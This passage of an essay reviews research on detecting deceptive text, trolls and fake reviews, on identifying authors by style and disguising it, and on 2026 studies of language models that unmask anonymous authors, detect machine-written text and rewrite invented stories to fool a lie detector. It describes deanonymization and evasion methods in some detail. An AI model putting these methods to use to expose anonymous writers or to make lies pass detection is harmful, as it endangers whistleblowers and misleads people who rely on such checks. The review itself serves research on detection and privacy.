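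Even if the pooled accuracy held everywhere, a program with that accuracy would not be a practical lie detector. Suppose a website receives 1,000 reviews, of which 50 are fake, and the program classifies 74.4 percent of both kinds correctly. It catches about 37 of the fake reviews but also flags about 243 of the 950 honest ones, so only 13 percent of the reviews it flags are fake. At the upper end of the estimate the survey mentions, 150 of the reviews would be fake, and so would about a third of those flagged. Real detectors can adjust their threshold to flag fewer texts, but then they miss more fakes.

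### Comparing messages and watching accounts

Gröndahl and Asokan conclude that a site should look beyond style and compare what texts say. This suits trolling and other manipulative writing, where the falsehood may lie in the writer's purpose rather than in any one sentence. In the troll studies they review, the most common cue was negative emotion, which angry but honest commenters also express.

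In one of these studies, Mihaylov and Nakov tried to detect trolls in a news community's forums. Some were paid to post, and others were users whom fellow commenters had accused of trolling. The detector reached an F1 score of 80 percent for the paid trolls and 78 percent for the accused ones. Among the text features, plain word counts worked well and abstract grammatical features did not, which suggests that subject matter helped the detector more than style did. Non-linguistic features, such as data on user behavior, were more effective than any text feature. The score for accused trolls needs careful interpretation, because a detector trained on accusations learns to predict whom other users accuse, and some of those people may only have been unpopular.

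Mihaylov and colleagues compared each comment with the news article it appeared under. They expected trolls to cite articles misleadingly to support their own views, so a mismatch could indicate a troll. Adding this measure improved the classification. Researchers trying to debunk rumours use similar comparisons.

A site can also compare messages with one another. Fake reviewers who are paid by the piece have a reason to reuse their work, so several researchers have looked for reviews that repeat each other's wording or meaning. Narisawa and colleagues scored texts by how unusual their repeated strings of characters were, and obtained F1 scores between 50 and 80 percent. Uemura and colleagues used the number of similar documents in the collection, and obtained scores between 66 and 73 percent. Lau and colleagues looked for overlap in meaning, which can reveal a copy even after the spammer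 has changed the words.

These scores are no higher than those of many style-based detectors on their own data, so they don't establish the survey's claim that comparison works better. The scores come from different collections of texts, and the survey cites no experiment that tries both approaches on the same texts across several domains. The argument for comparison is mainly theoretical. Two copies of a message resemble each other whether they praise a hotel or a politician, so a program can match them without having learned the domain's vocabulary. But comparison requires other texts or known facts to check against, and a single fake hotel review from a new account may match no other text and contradict no known fact.

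None of these methods reveals intent, as Gröndahl and Asokan acknowledge. Comparing a claim with established facts can show that it is false, but not that the writer knew it. Repetition doesn't prove an intent to deceive either, because a charity may ask thousands of sincere supporters to send the same letter. Records of behaviour have the same limit, since someone who posts a false rumour in ten forums because he believes it leaves much the same traces as someone who made it up. A site may have good reason to remove both sets of posts, and it can do so without deciding who lied.

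## Disguised authors and machine-written text

A program that writes or rewrites a text can leave a mark that holds across subjects, even though an intention to deceive may not. Translation software, for example, tends to repeat the same wordings. Anyone who has the software can run a few thousand texts through it and train a classifier to recognise the output. Gröndahl and Asokan apply this idea to authors who disguise their style and to machine-written reviews. They argue that in both cases a detector can work if its builder knows which program to look for, but that a single detector is unlikely to work for every such program.

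### Identifying authors by style

Programs that identify authors usually count simple things, such as punctuation marks, words like "the" and "of", and sequences of two or three characters. These counts tend to work better than abstract grammatical features, partly because even a short text contains plenty of characters. Gröndahl and Asokan report that Zheng and colleagues picked the right author out of 20 candidates 97.69 percent of the time, using between 30 and 92 articles by each. Narayanan and colleagues picked the right blogger out of 100,000 blogs in over 20 percent of cases, compared with the 0.001 percent expected from guessing.

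Because of results like the first, the survey considers the deanonymization attack most threatening when there are few candidates, but 97.69 percent probably exaggerates what an employer could achieve with 20 suspects. Zheng and colleagues' features include subject keywords, and people often return to the same subjects, so a program may recognise an author by topic. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, largely removed this advantage. On an older collection with 40 candidates, their classifier correctly attributed 82 percent of texts when both the training and test texts came from people's existing writing. They then asked new participants to describe their neighbourhood, a subject unlikely to appear in their earlier writing. With 20 candidates who did not disguise their writing, the classifier correctly attributed only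 30 percent of the essays. This is still six times the rate expected by chance, so the threat is real, though smaller than the older figures suggest.

### Disguising a style

The simplest disguise is to write differently on purpose. When participants in an experiment by Wang and colleagues tried this, the classifier picked the right author from 20 candidates 4.3 percent of the time, slightly below the 5 percent expected from guessing. However, each participant disguised only one essay of about 500 words. Gröndahl and Asokan consider manual disguise too laborious for regular use, so their third question is about using programs instead.

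The most common automatic method of disguising an author's style in the survey is round-trip translation, in which a program translates an English text into another language and back, replacing some of the author's wording. Day and colleagues' program identified the author correctly 54 percent of the time from the original texts, but only 6 percent after a round trip through Spanish and 10 percent after one through Chinese. The translation left its own trace, however. Another program recognised Spanish as the intermediate language with 93 percent accuracy, and with 98 percent after three round trips.

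As Wang and colleagues point out, knowing the intermediate language of a round-trip translation does not immediately endanger the author. It may suggest that somebody has disguised the text, although a Spanish speaker who used the same software with no intent to deceive might leave similar marks. Knowing which tool was used can also help identify the author. Caliskan and Greenstadt chose features suited to translated text and still identified authors 92 percent of the time after translation. Only three of the seven studies of round-trip translation in the survey reported that it hid the author.

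The loss of meaning is easy to see in the output of A4NT, a program made up of two neural networks. The first classifies texts by author, and the second learns to rewrite sentences so that the first misclassifies them. The second was also penalised in training for changing the meaning, but when A4NT's developers used it to turn Barack Obama's style into Donald Trump's, it changed "because i do care" to "because they don't care".

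Gröndahl and Asokan's *Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing* (2019), presented at a privacy conference in 2020, proposed a method called ParChoice. It generates many versions of a sentence by swapping synonyms, changing the grammar and altering the spelling, then selects the version that a stand-in for the attacker's classifier is least likely to attribute to the author. The researchers judged 54 to 61 percent of ParChoice's rewrites acceptable, depending on the collection, compared with 6 to 44 percent for A4NT. A4NT's best figure came almost entirely from sentences it had returned unchanged. Twenty independent readers rated similarity of meaning at an average of 2.7 out of 5 for ParChoice and 1.7 for A4NT. ParChoice is a clear improvement, but an author would still have to check every sentence.

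Like the other methods the researchers tested, ParChoice is less effective against an attacker who has the same tool. In a test with two bloggers, whom the researchers call Alice and Bob, a classifier recognised 88 percent of Alice's sentences before rewriting and 36 percent afterwards. When the researchers added rewritten sentences to the classifier's training texts, it recognised 88 percent again.

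Gröndahl and Asokan report one exception. Retraining made the classifier worse when ParChoice chose its paraphrases at random. They take this to mean that randomness can partly solve the problem. But an attacker who noticed the decline could go back to the original classifier. Random paraphrasing had hidden little, since that classifier still recognised 74 percent of Alice's randomly paraphrased sentences and 89 percent of Bob's.

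### Identification and rewriting with language models

Recent language models can name some authors without a list of candidates. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked models to name the author of a single text without web access or writing samples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 percent of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model could hardly have memorised them. It also gave the right username for 69 percent of comments by very active Reddit users. When it stated a confidence of at least 25 percent, it was right 87 percent of the time.

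These successes do not prove that each author has a constant style, because the model may have used the specialism and favourite objections that a conference review can reveal. The journalist Kelsey Piper describes a much smaller but more varied test in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. She gave Claude Opus 4.7 unpublished texts that included a school progress report, part of a fantasy novel and a fifteen-year-old college application essay, and it named her each time. The range of subjects suggests that style played some part, but the model's explanations were often nonsense, so they don't show which features mattered.

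Claude could not identify Piper's friends who had published little under their own names, and in several cases it named other people from the same circle instead. This fits a result in the survey. Neal and colleagues sorted 1,000 authors by style and got only 16 clusters, which suggests that some of what looks like a personal style may be shared by a group.

Desai and colleagues found a similar limit. Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of 92 percent of stories by writers it reported knowing well, but of none of the 91 by unknown authors. To find a less prolific writer, an attacker still needs candidates and samples of their work. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had an older model, GPT-4.1, search the web to find who wrote each news article. Its list of 20 candidates included the true author for 1.2 percent of the articles. With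 a database of journalists and their earlier articles, this rose to 78.1 percent.

Rewriting a comment in another style doesn't hide the biographical details that remain in it, so an attacker may not need to analyse style. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to match LinkedIn profiles with accounts on the technology forum Hacker News. The models summarised what each person had revealed about jobs, education and interests, searched about 89,000 accounts for similar summaries, and compared the closest ones. They found 45.1 percent of the matching accounts, and 99 percent of the matches they proposed were correct. An older method that compared fixed attributes, such as city and employer, found 0.1 percent. The rate is probably lower for people who guard their anonymity, because everyone in the test had once linked the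 two profiles publicly.

The survey's second answer therefore still holds, but it now understates the danger to people who have published a lot, who can be at risk even when the attacker has no short list of candidate authors.

Language models have also improved the defence. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had a small model describe an author's style from five samples and then rewrite other texts without those features. A classifier's F1 score for identifying ten bloggers fell from 66 to 26 percent, and its score for nine writers of Google reviews fell from 77 to 21. When the attacker retrained the classifier on rewritten reviews, its score rose only to 35. The model can run on a personal computer. This matters because Wang and colleagues warn that a whistleblower who sends a text to an online service may reveal more than their writing style would have.

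The rewrites are fluent, but they can alter the meaning. In one example, an "article on human stupidity" became a "piece about human behavior patterns", which loses the insult. Khan and colleagues also acknowledge that a lower identification score may come partly from lost content. They tested the rewrites against fairly small classifiers. Desai and colleagues tested far stronger models and report that rewriting with AI only partly protects an author from them. The survey's third answer, that automatic disguise is not yet reliable, still holds in 2026, although the tools are much better.

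### Machine-written reviews

Gröndahl and Asokan treat a machine-written review as a deception about identity, because readers are meant to think a person wrote it. They see no reason to expect such a review to contain the usual cues to lying, since the generator learns from mostly genuine reviews and imitates their wording. If honest guests often write "I" and describe their dinner in detail, its reviews will too.

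Yao and colleagues trained a neural network to write restaurant reviews one character at a time. Neither classifiers using a range of linguistic features, nor a plagiarism detector, nor 594 crowd workers could reliably tell its reviews from those on the review site Yelp. But the character frequencies of the generated reviews differed statistically from those of the training reviews, and Yao and colleagues proposed using this difference as a defence.

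Juuti and colleagues adapted translation software to generate reviews from details such as a restaurant's name, food and rating. Participants in their user study failed to detect an average of 3.5 out of 4 of these reviews, compared with 0.8 out of 4 made by the earlier method. Yet a classifier learned to detect the new reviews from words, grammatical patterns and measures of readability, with an F1 score of 97 percent.

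Gröndahl and Asokan concluded that detecting generated text requires knowledge of the generator. This was a fair reading of the evidence in 2019, since researchers had built the successful detectors for generators they already had. Website operators usually do not know which program a spammer used, so Gröndahl and Asokan did not consider the problem solved.

### Detecting unfamiliar generators

The 2026 study by Desai and colleagues is a hard test of this conclusion. It used about 36,000 documents from 24 collections, including student essays, news, fiction and academic writing. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon, given only written instructions, detected 97 percent of the fully machine-written texts, as did Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector trained for the task. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. Two co-authors work for companies whose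 products the study evaluates, one at Pangram Labs and the other at Google DeepMind.

Many of the documents had been public for years and might have been in the models' training data. The researchers therefore tested 200 stories newer than the detectors' training data, and accuracy fell by at most 3.4 percent compared with the older fiction. On 1,000 news articles newer than all the models, the leading language models flagged between 0.5 and 5 percent of those that Pangram had classified as human-written. Some of these may be false positives, and others may be machine-written articles that Pangram missed.

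These results contradict the strict form of the survey's conclusion, because a detector can now recognise machine-written text even when its builder doesn't know which generator produced it. A weaker form may still be true. The language models were probably trained on a good deal of machine-written text, and several studies cited by Desai and colleagues find that AI writing is becoming more uniform. A detector trained on text from several generators may therefore already have much of the information needed to recognise text from a new one. This ability is recent. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was 55 percent accurate at judging whether a person or a machine had written the prose, while Fable 5.2 was 94 percent accurate on the same sample.

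Identifying which generator wrote a text is harder than detecting that the text is machine-written. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the right company for 98 percent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts from the eight other developers in the test, no model identified the right developer more than 35 percent of the time.

Rewriting also makes detection harder. When a model had written up or edited a person's ideas, sometimes changing only a few words, Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the prose to a machine 81 percent of the time. When people had retold machine-invented stories in their own words, Fable correctly attributed the prose to a human every time and the ideas to a machine in 98 percent of cases, compared with 30 to 80 percent for other leading commercial models. A generator's choice and arrangement of events can evidently leave a trace even after a person has replaced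 its wording.

The documents averaged about 750 words, much longer than most online reviews, so a detector may do worse on a three-sentence review. Even a perfect AI-text detector could not determine whether a review is honest. It may flag an honest review that a hotel guest tidied up with a language model. If a paid reviewer invents a stay and writes every word by hand, the detector would correctly classify the review as human-written. Some sites may want to remove machine-written reviews anyway, but they would need other evidence to call them dishonest.

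### Machine rewriting of lies

A liar can also ask a language model to rewrite a false statement. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, tested how this affects a lie detector. They trained a classifier to tell remembered personal stories from invented ones, and it was right 78 percent of the time. They selected stories that it had classified correctly with at least 80 percent confidence. People and the language model Llama 3.3 had up to ten attempts to reverse the verdict by rewriting a story without changing its meaning, and saw the classifier's response after each attempt.

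The researchers excluded some data, including the 70 human rewrites that strayed furthest from the original meaning. They then compared 223 series of attempts by people with 278 by the model.

| Task | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie look truthful | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true statement look deceptive | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People changed their wording in opposite directions for the two tasks. To make a true story look false, for instance, they used more words about thinking and gave less sensory detail. Llama made much the same changes for both tasks. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that it lacks a usable representation of the cues to deception, possibly because developers train such models to be honest. Their main experiment used only one attacking model, which was much weaker than the best of late 2026, so newer models might not share this limitation.

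The researchers also asked Llama to paraphrase the stories without mentioning deception. A single plain paraphrase made 35.4 percent of the invented stories pass as truthful, compared with 53.8 percent on the first attempt when the prompt stated the aim. Some change was likely anyway, because the researchers had picked stories on which the classifier was unusually confident. But they picked the true stories in the same way, and plain paraphrasing made only 0.8 percent of those look deceptive. Llama's ordinary wording apparently resembled what this classifier had learned to treat as truthful. Since paraphrasing didn't make the invented stories any truer, the classifier must have relied partly on wording that a liar can replace without changing the lie.

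The rewriting also left traces that let two further classifiers tell original stories from rewritten ones with about 80 percent accuracy, when half of the texts were rewrites. People and Llama both produced rewrites, which included true and invented stories. A site that used such a classifier could learn that a statement had probably been rewritten, but not whether it was a lie.
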